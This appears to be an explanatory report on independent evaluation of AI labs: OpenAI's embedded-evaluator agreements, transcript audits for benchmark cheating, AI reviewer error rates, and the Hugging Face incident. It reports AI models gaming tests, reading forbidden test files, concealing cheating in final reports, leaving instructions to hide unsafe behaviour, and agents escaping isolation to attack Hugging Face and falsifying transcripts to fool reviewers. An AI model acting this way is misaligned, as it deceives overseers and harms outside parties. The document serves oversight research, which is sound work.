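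Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire may well help OpenAI train safer models, but the agreement gives outsiders little reason to trust OpenAI's claims more.

All four assessments concern either alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, or the safeguards around the model. None is meant to check OpenAI's published benchmark scores. If Larch signed the same four agreements, Apollo or METR might discover that Larch's model special-cases invoices to satisfy graders. The dropped crashes and the choice of the best run would probably fall outside every evaluator's scope, although one might notice them by accident.

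### What Transluce may see and publish

Transluce's agreement comes closest to an inspection of a developer's own tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site and review selected evaluations that OpenAI runs on its models after training. The staff want to know how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

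Transluce can read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, as well as the raw chain of thought of the models it receives. It can also read OpenAI's safety case documentation, which sets out the company's argument that a system is safe enough, and run some of its own tests and tools on the models.

Transluce therefore gets deeper access to OpenAI's test records than to its models, which suits a search for flawed tests. If one of OpenAI's deception tests used a grader that missed politely worded lies, Transluce could find those lies in the old transcripts, then rerun the test to see whether the problem persists. Transluce's six weeks include the end-of-year holidays, but they are still much longer than the week or so that outside evaluators had with some of Anthropic's models.

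Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This disclosure rule discourages refusals. If Larch declined to show the transcripts of a particular test, readers would learn that it had and could draw their own conclusions. The rule works less well when an evaluator never asks for a record because it doesn't know the record exists.

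OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce says this could limit the evidence it can share, which suggests it expects to accept at least some requests. It can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

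The other, more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Larch, for example, might have an internal model that is stronger than the one it sells and deceives its graders in a third of tests, while the commercial model rarely does. An evaluator under these terms could publish only the reassuring result about the commercial model. The report would be accurate, but readers would get the wrong impression of what Larch was running internally. It is unclear whether Transluce could warn readers in general terms, or publish the results if OpenAI later released the model.

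Companies have accepted less sweeping rules. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each of the four companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies could veto details, but the public report could still cover internal models.

Transluce will send all its findings, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee. If that process fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. A manager at OpenAI therefore can't keep a finding from the committee by redacting it. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment, and the public would have to trust it to act on findings they couldn't read.

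### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo's agreement includes more detailed rules about conversations. Its six researchers will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions or controls), that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The concern has some basis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

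Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and training runs, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is hard for Apollo to enforce, since unfavourable information about a model will often also reveal something about how OpenAI built it.

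Under the attestation rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose a Larch engineer tells an evaluator that the company dropped six crashed tasks from its coding score. The evaluator could look for the crashes in the run records. If they are there, Larch doesn't need to attest to anything, though it might still ask for redactions. If the records are out of scope, the evaluator has to ask Larch to confirm the engineer's account. If Larch refuses, the evaluator would report only that Larch had declined to attest to something relevant and how this limited the evaluator's conclusions.

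There are decent reasons for the rule. An engineer may misremember, or may know about one run and assume the others went the same way. A formal attestation also commits the company to a statement, and a false one would be much harder to excuse than a false casual remark. The rule is most restrictive for information that was never written down, such as why a team chose one checkpoint over another or stopped a test early. This often includes evidence of motive, which distinguishes deliberate gaming from a mistake.

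OpenAI also chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR. An employee who wanted to report a manipulated test in confidence therefore could not safely go to the embedded evaluators. Even an approved employee might hesitate, because a request for attestation could show OpenAI who had talked.

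OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the list, and that assessors have a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. This would help an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but would do little for one who could learn of a problem only through an unexpected conversation.

### Who controls the report

Before the November agreements, the companies and evaluators argued about what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

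Both companies at least partly disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

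Anthropic's position on new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in September, because a right to approve a report is a form of editorial control, even if the company means to use it only temporarily. The first evaluator Anthropic chose was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty's first embedded report could need the company's approval. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it said that details of Faculty's access and reporting were still being worked out. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

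OpenAI's November terms fit its October statement better. Neither Apollo nor Transluce describes OpenAI as having a right to approve conclusions, and both can explain how redactions affected their work. Evaluators had weaker rights in a pilot that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

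If a redaction is disclosed, readers know that something is missing and can give the conclusion less weight, but they still can't check it. If Transluce concluded that one of OpenAI's deception tests was sound, but OpenAI removed the transcripts and the description of the grader, readers would have to rely on Transluce's judgment. An expert who suspected that Transluce had missed a flaw in the grader would be unable to look for it.

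Companies can also influence a report without using any contractual right. METR and Redwood edited the report on their investigation of the Hugging Face attack for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator with complete editorial control could have the same worry, because the developer decides whether to invite anyone back.

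### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Evaluators have tried to set common terms so that none has to bargain alone. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. In every assessment, SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people create biological threats, follows principles that expand on AEF-1.

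If evaluators describe their conditions in the same format, readers can compare reports more easily. They could see, for instance, that one group read transcripts of the developer's past runs while another relied on a summary. But documenting the conditions doesn't improve them, so a report can follow a standard's format and still describe very poor access.

In September evaluators also published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions. According to Reuters, it calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

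The November agreements partly meet the first of these demands. Apollo and Transluce control their conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence they publish, and Transluce must leave out results on internal-only models. The agreements fall well short on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest demand to assess. Transluce can take a dispute to the board committee, which gives it some protection during the pilot, but its published terms don't guarantee that OpenAI will invite it back after an unwelcome report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could penalise a harsh report by offering less access next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told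 Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### The dispute over employee-level access

The companies limit access mainly to protect trade secrets. People familiar with the October talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

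It is reasonable to worry that an evaluator who reads OpenAI's training code in January could be working at Anthropic in March. Physical controls can't stop evaluators from remembering what they read, but they can prevent many other leaks. In the summer pilot, the METR and Redwood researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and they still had access to internal code.

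Protecting trade secrets more clearly justifies limiting what evaluators take with them than limiting what they see. But the two limits are hard to separate in practice, because commercially sensitive information may also be needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how OpenAI rewards its models during training would interest a competitor, but Apollo needs it to judge whether training rewarded subversion.

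OpenAI also defended its terms by telling Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The White House Accord calls for independent reviews without explaining how anyone should conduct them. But OpenAI did have proposals to work from, including one METR published in October, which said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. The lack of a settled standard explains why the terms vary, but not why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised.

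Critics object to the narrow scopes and to the control over conversations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The Slack messages would be especially useful for detecting gaming by developers. Someone who chooses the best of five runs because it looks better will rarely record that in a test database, but may well write it to a colleague.

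Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what evaluators examine, or set different terms for each evaluator. It also reports that Transluce can speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce describes the approval as applying to the Transluce staff who take part, and the published terms don't mention interviews with OpenAI's researchers.

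Apollo thinks the access should go further. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports its view that real independence requires employee-level access, including any records needed to detect a developer that is trying to hide bad news. In the same article, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, argues that without training records nobody can establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Larch could likewise have trained on the 100 bugs, and the transcripts of its test runs might show only a model that repaired them quickly.

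Mowshowitz takes a more favourable view than most critics. He calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. But he also thinks the terms plainly fail to meet Altman's pledge, and he suspects OpenAI is backing away from it because its announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the pledge. He seems right about both the value and the shortfall, since the agreements give evaluators records they could rarely see before but not employee-level access.

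Three former safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they were worried that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's words about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

Korbak worked with evaluators, but NPR's report doesn't establish whether OpenAI fired him for that. It describes the former employees' concerns about the programme but doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators, particularly since OpenAI knows which employees it has approved to talk to them.

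### When the first reports are due

By early December 2026, the November agreements had produced little for outsiders to judge. Transluce's six-week pilot was just beginning and would run into January 2027. Apollo had not said when its four months would start, but even if they began on the day of the announcement, they would not end until mid-March. According to Infobae, Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study could reveal more about developer gaming than the pilot, because it would cover what OpenAI does with an inconvenient result.

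## What gaming can auditors find by reading transcripts?

People other than embedded evaluators also search transcripts. Evaluators keep transcripts of their own tests, and some benchmarks publish the transcripts behind their leaderboards. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives SWE-bench as an example. After users discovered that models could look up future fixes in a task's version history, outsiders searched the published transcripts to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard.

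*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on hacking tasks, found that most published evaluations report how often a model passed without checking how it passed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate their models' hacking abilities, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic did exclude cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores.

Large evaluations can produce more text than anyone can read closely. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 20 large software projects and recorded 1,300 attempts. The agents processed an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. With that much text, an auditor has to read a sample, use software to search the whole set, or do both.

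### Cheating built into the harness

In a 2026 audit, Stein and colleagues searched transcripts from several public benchmarks and found that Pilot, a coding agent, had read forbidden test files in 415 of 429 Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts. On Larch's benchmark, the equivalent would be opening the file with the twelve test invoices before repairing the code.

A rate of 97% suggests that Pilot's set-up is the cause, since a model acting on its own initiative would probably look for the tests on some tasks and not others. Auditors can't tell from the transcripts whether Pilot's developers intended this or how much reading the test files helped. Pilot may have been able to solve many of the tasks anyway, so auditors can't simply subtract the 415 rule violations from its score.

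When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected runs of ForgeCode, another coding agent, its score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%, a drop of about nine of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. That drop is larger than the variation between single runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The corrected score is an estimate, because it depends on how closely the substitute runs match what ForgeCode would have done without the advantage.

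Stein and colleagues also found that a harness for USACO, a benchmark of programming contest problems, inserted solutions for 107 of the 307 problems, probably because of a bug. A developer could have used that harness in good faith and published an inflated score for every model it tested. The inserted solutions were visible in the transcripts.

Stein and colleagues later lowered one of their own counts. That is to their credit, but it also means that such figures are best treated as provisional until somebody else has gone through the same transcripts. (Terminal-Bench has since adopted new rules.)

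### Why auditors compare transcripts

Stein and colleagues' system groups similar transcripts, and an AI agent then searches the groups for violations, examining related transcripts together.

Suppose that Larch's harness adds a hint to the instructions for each bug. In the invoice run, the hint says to round the total only once, at the end. A reader who sees only this transcript, or a reviewer that judges each transcript separately, could easily take the hint for part of the task. But if the transcript for a calendar bug has a hint about leap years, and forty other transcripts each have a hint that matches the fix, the harness is clearly supplying answers. Comparing Larch's transcripts with another developer's runs on the same bugs would make this clearer still, because the other runs would have no hints.

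Grouping transcripts also reduces how much an auditor has to read. If the auditor finds one run that copied a published answer, similar runs are probably in the same group, so the auditor can concentrate the search there.

CAISI's review of its own past evaluations shows how patterns across transcripts can help locate the cause of a problem. On its internal version of CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark on which GPT-4o flooded a server with random data, CAISI found that several models had bypassed the intended flaw on the same few tasks. That suggests that the tasks had loopholes. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found only o3 passing tasks by reading newer versions of the code, which suggests that the cause lay more with o3 than with the tasks. If a problem appears on many tasks but only with one harness, as with Pilot, the harness is probably the cause.

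Comparing transcripts can also reveal unreported differences in settings. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this from transcripts the other evaluators had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly say which setting it preferred. An auditor could also read transcripts to check whether Larch gave its own model internet access and denied it to rivals' models.

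### How many transcripts to read

CyBench is a benchmark of hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Many of the challenges come from old competitions, and people have posted solutions online. Stein and colleagues found that the model used published answers in 16 of 464 successful CyBench transcripts (about 3.4%).

Suppose an auditor picks 20 of the 464 transcripts at random and recognizes any cheating in them. Since 16 of the 464 contain cheating, the chance that the first contains none is 448/464, the chance that the second also contains none is 447/463, and so on. Multiplying the twenty fractions gives about 0.49, so the auditor has roughly an even chance of seeing any cheating. Reading about 80 transcripts raises that chance to 95%, but those 80 would contain, on average, fewer than three of the 16, so the auditor would have only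 a rough idea of how often cheating happened.

A reader who overlooks half of the cheats would need about 160 transcripts to have the same 95% chance of noticing one. Pilot is a much easier case, because anyone who opened two of its 429 transcripts at random had a 99.9% chance of opening at least one that contained the evidence. An auditor who reads a small sample is therefore likely to find what a harness does in nearly every run but miss what a model does only occasionally.

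Mohl and colleagues give a more general rule for an auditor who reads a sample and finds nothing. If 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contained a particular flaw, the chance of drawing 59 in a row without it would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So an auditor who never misses the flaw and finds none in about 60 transcripts can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 5% of the benchmark's transcripts. An auditor who catches only half of the cases would need to read about 120.

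This calculation works only if the 60 transcripts are drawn at random from the whole set. It fails if Larch chooses which ones to hand over, or if it provides five runs on each of twelve bugs. It also assumes that somebody checks every suspected case and rules out false alarms. Allowing 5% is generous for a benchmark score, because cheating in just under 5% of runs could raise Larch's result by nearly five points, while Anthropic advises scepticism about differences smaller than three.

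Estimating how common the cheating is requires reading more transcripts than ruling out a high rate. Mohl and colleagues suggest reading about 200, which would usually put the estimate within five percentage points of the true rate if that rate is below 10%.

### How AI reviewers work

Spot checks can miss rare cheating, so CAISI had AI models read all of its transcripts, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each reviewer model receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what not to flag. It rates its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and lists the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to the evidence. CAISI averaged the ratings of several reviewer models and reported cases with an average of at least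 5.

People then checked every successful cheat CAISI reported. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover cheats the software had missed, so NIST presents the rates as lower bounds. The rates were 0.3% of transcripts on CyBench and 0.1% for looking up solutions on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 4.8% for grader gaming on CVE-Bench.

The CyBench rate is about a tenth of what Stein and colleagues found, but the two can't be compared directly because they divided by successful transcripts only, and the tests may have used different models and internet access rules. CAISI found only four successful cases on CyBench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

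Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison guessed a CyBench flag at least once without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts at the challenges. None of the guesses were right. Whether an auditor should report failed attempts depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. They don't affect the score, but they suggest that the model would take a shortcut if one worked.

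Desai and colleagues therefore count attempted and successful cheating separately. Their AI-assisted audit gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 means the agent took some step towards cheating, such as probing the grader, and 0.85 or above means it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. They call the cheating successful only if the submission also passed. They report cheating behaviour in 13.8% of runs, but this figure includes attempts, so it is not the rate of false passes.

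*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* similarly has its AI judge record separately whether the benchmark had a flaw, whether the agent ignored, came across or used that flaw, and whether the score is misleading as a result. If Larch's test leaves the fixed invoicing library in a folder that the model never opens, the benchmark needs repair, but that run's score is sound.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

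AI reviewers look very good at detecting reward hacking in some tests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six models on about 5,000 transcripts of honest work and reward hacking. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962, which means it would rate a random cheating transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one about 96% of the time. Two models with complete results exceeded 93% accuracy.

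The weakest of the six wrongly flagged 35.3% of honest transcripts, and the most careful wrongly flagged 2.2%. When cheating is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Among the 448 honest CyBench transcripts, these rates would produce about 158 and about 10 false alarms, respectively, which people would have to sort from at most 16 real cases.

Accuracy also fell on the transcripts that matter most here, those in which agents used tools over many steps. For four of the models, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on two collections of such transcripts, and the share of cheats they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these collections also differed from the others in subject, length and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. They also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, on which reviewers would probably do no better.

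Mohl and colleagues tested reviewers on transcripts from widely used agent benchmarks, and the results were less impressive. They looked for four flaws that can make a score misleading. In the table, "caught" is the share of flawed transcripts the reviewer flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound ones it flagged.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
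|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within the model's reach | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

The top row is the most relevant to cheating. GPT-5.4 caught more leaked answers than Sonnet, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Counting a transcript as suspicious if either model flagged it raised the share caught to only 75% and falsely flagged 20% of sound transcripts. Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize their reviewers' performance, and they consider the results a reasonable lower bound.

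Many of the errors came from not understanding the benchmark. On CVE-Bench, the reviewers flagged almost every transcript for improper access to information, probably because hacking tasks mostly involve finding information that somebody tried to protect. On a customer service benchmark, GPT-5.4 flagged a leak when one party to the conversation told the other an order number. CAISI had similar trouble and found that its reviewers became much more reliable when it gave them the intended solutions. Clearer rules in the task instructions also reduced false alarms. Larch could therefore weaken an audit by withholding the reference solutions and the rules that applied to the test, even if it shared every transcript.

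Human error rates are harder to estimate, because these studies mostly use human judgments to decide whether the AI was right. Mohl and colleagues assume in one calculation that people catch 80% of violations, but they didn't measure this. Their five human graders reasonably disagreed about what counted as a violation, and may have missed some in long transcripts full of code. They could also see the AI reviewers' conclusions when grading the final test set, which may have drawn them towards the AI's answers and made the AI look more accurate than it was.

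Adding a second AI reviewer is of limited help, because agreement between the two doesn't prove that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. But on 25 cases selected largely for their difficulty, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases and matched the human label in only 18 of them, though the human could have been wrong in some of the other five. CAISI found disagreement useful for identifying unclear rules, so it looked for transcripts on which its reviewers differed.

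### When models admit to cheating

Some cheating is easy to catch because the model describes it. *Truthgate* (2026) gave Claude models coding tasks, including impossible versions that they could pass only by cheating. An AI judge caught all 55 cheats that occurred naturally, even when it read only the model's final report, and raised 5 false alarms in 202 other cases. The study checked 46 cheats for disclosure, and the model had disclosed all of them.

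*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found much less candour. It examined 467 cases in which five models passed a test by breaking the written specification. In 97% of them, the model identified the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning. Only 55% of the final reports disclosed this conflict even partly, and 22% said or implied that the code followed the specification. An auditor who read only the reports would have missed many of these conflicts, which is a strong argument for giving auditors the raw chain of thought.

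Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is no substitute for reading the transcript. AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all of them cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it.

### Correcting the score

An auditor who finds the cheating may still not know what the honest score would have been. Suppose Larch's model fixed 60 of the 100 bugs and downloaded the fixes for another eleven. The score is 71% if the auditor counts the downloads as successes, 60% if the auditor counts them as failures, and about 67% (60 out of 89) if the auditor discards those eleven tasks.

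Counting the downloads as failures assumes that the model couldn't have fixed those bugs honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them assumes that the eleven bugs were about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful because a model may be more likely to look for a shortcut when it is stuck.

METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a much larger scale. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed methods as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated on its standard harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task,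 it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the estimates robust. Anything beyond 270 hours is well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The middle estimate's interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work, so that estimate rules out very little.

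Reading the transcripts kept METR from publishing a wildly misleading number, but it couldn't produce a valid one. An evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to get one, which requires continued access to the model. Stein and colleagues could at least estimate a corrected score for ForgeCode by replacing the affected runs. An auditor who receives only Larch's old transcripts might be able to show that the 71% is wrong, but not what the score should be.

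Even a second run might not settle how prone a model is to cheat. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task affect the cheating rate, and *Every Model Cheats* provides strong evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest tendency to cheat in the study, at 65.2%, but this fell to zero when the instructions severely warned against cheating. Eight other models still got some passes by cheating under the same instructions, and they shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. A cheating rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the instructions the model received.

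### What a clean transcript leaves open

*Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes the training of AI models for hacking, includes rules for auditing transcripts. Auditors mark a transcript "clean" if enough of it is visible and it contains no concrete evidence of cheating. According to the rules, this verdict doesn't prove that the model solved the task or that no invisible cheating occurred. If evidence is missing or truncated, auditors mark the transcript "uncertain". This is sensible because a developer should gain nothing by providing incomplete records.

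A transcript may not show cheating if the model remembers the answer, as it might if Larch had trained it on the 100 bugs. Mohl and colleagues found a possible case that was visible only because of a comment the model wrote. During a CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a program's secret key "is known to be" a particular word, then used that word to break in without having searched for the key. The AI reviewers and the human grader were unsure whether this was cheating or fair use of public knowledge.

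Copying can leave stronger evidence. In a SWE-bench Verified run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the version history and submitted the same fix, including the explanatory comments. The transcript showed it opening the file, which left little doubt about where the answer came from.

Mohl and colleagues also altered some tasks to give models access to the correct solution, but the transcripts rarely showed this clearly. Models often attempted the task in good faith, and sometimes submitted wrong answers of their own. When the researchers told models to reveal that they had the solution, for example by saying so, the AI reviewers almost always noticed. Detectors that do well on such examples may do much worse when a model reads the answer without mentioning it.

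Auditors can't find every problem by reading transcripts. A transcript may not show that the grader accepts wrong answers, and it won't show that Larch dropped six crashed tasks when it calculated the score. To find these problems, an auditor needs the grader's code and the full list of results, and must also rule out missing or substituted runs.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all of its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. It acknowledges that it can't fully guarantee this, and warns that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or try harder to hide their cheating.

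An auditor can state the limits more precisely by reporting the sample size and the reviewer's error rate. Suppose the auditor draws 80 of Larch's transcripts at random, uses a reviewer that catches 70% of leaked answers, and finds none. The auditor could say with 95% confidence that leaked answers affected no more than about 5% of the runs. That statement would cover only the kinds of leak the reviewer can recognise, and the 70% figure would have to come from tests on similar transcripts.

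## What did outside investigators learn from the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag, as in CyBench's challenges. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other, but hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found evidence four days later that its own agents were involved.

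OpenAI then let outsiders read the records of its own test runs.

### Three investigators and seven questions

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt say that METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. They couldn't keep any of that value as money, so their dependence on OpenAI for access probably put more pressure on them than money did.

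The agreement, reached on 29 July, limited the investigators to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added a seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

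The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded. METR had recently described what a fuller inquiry would cover, including causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could supply basic facts sooner.

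OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

### How the evidence grew

The investigators planned one two-day visit to OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, and the later visits changed their findings.

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more. It also gave them a copy of the message board the agents had set up to talk to each other, but only late on the last day. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for whatever they wanted. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth over the three visits.

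On the second visit, in early August, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

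For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the set. If the tracing was accurate, this result is consistent with the set including the agents behind anywhere above about 95% of all messages. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so Wijk and colleagues estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

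The outside investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this, one of their most important findings, if OpenAI had limited them to the original two days.

### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

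Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, because the flaw they had to use didn't give access to the flag. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out another way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a reviewer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way, so they set out to fool the reviewer.

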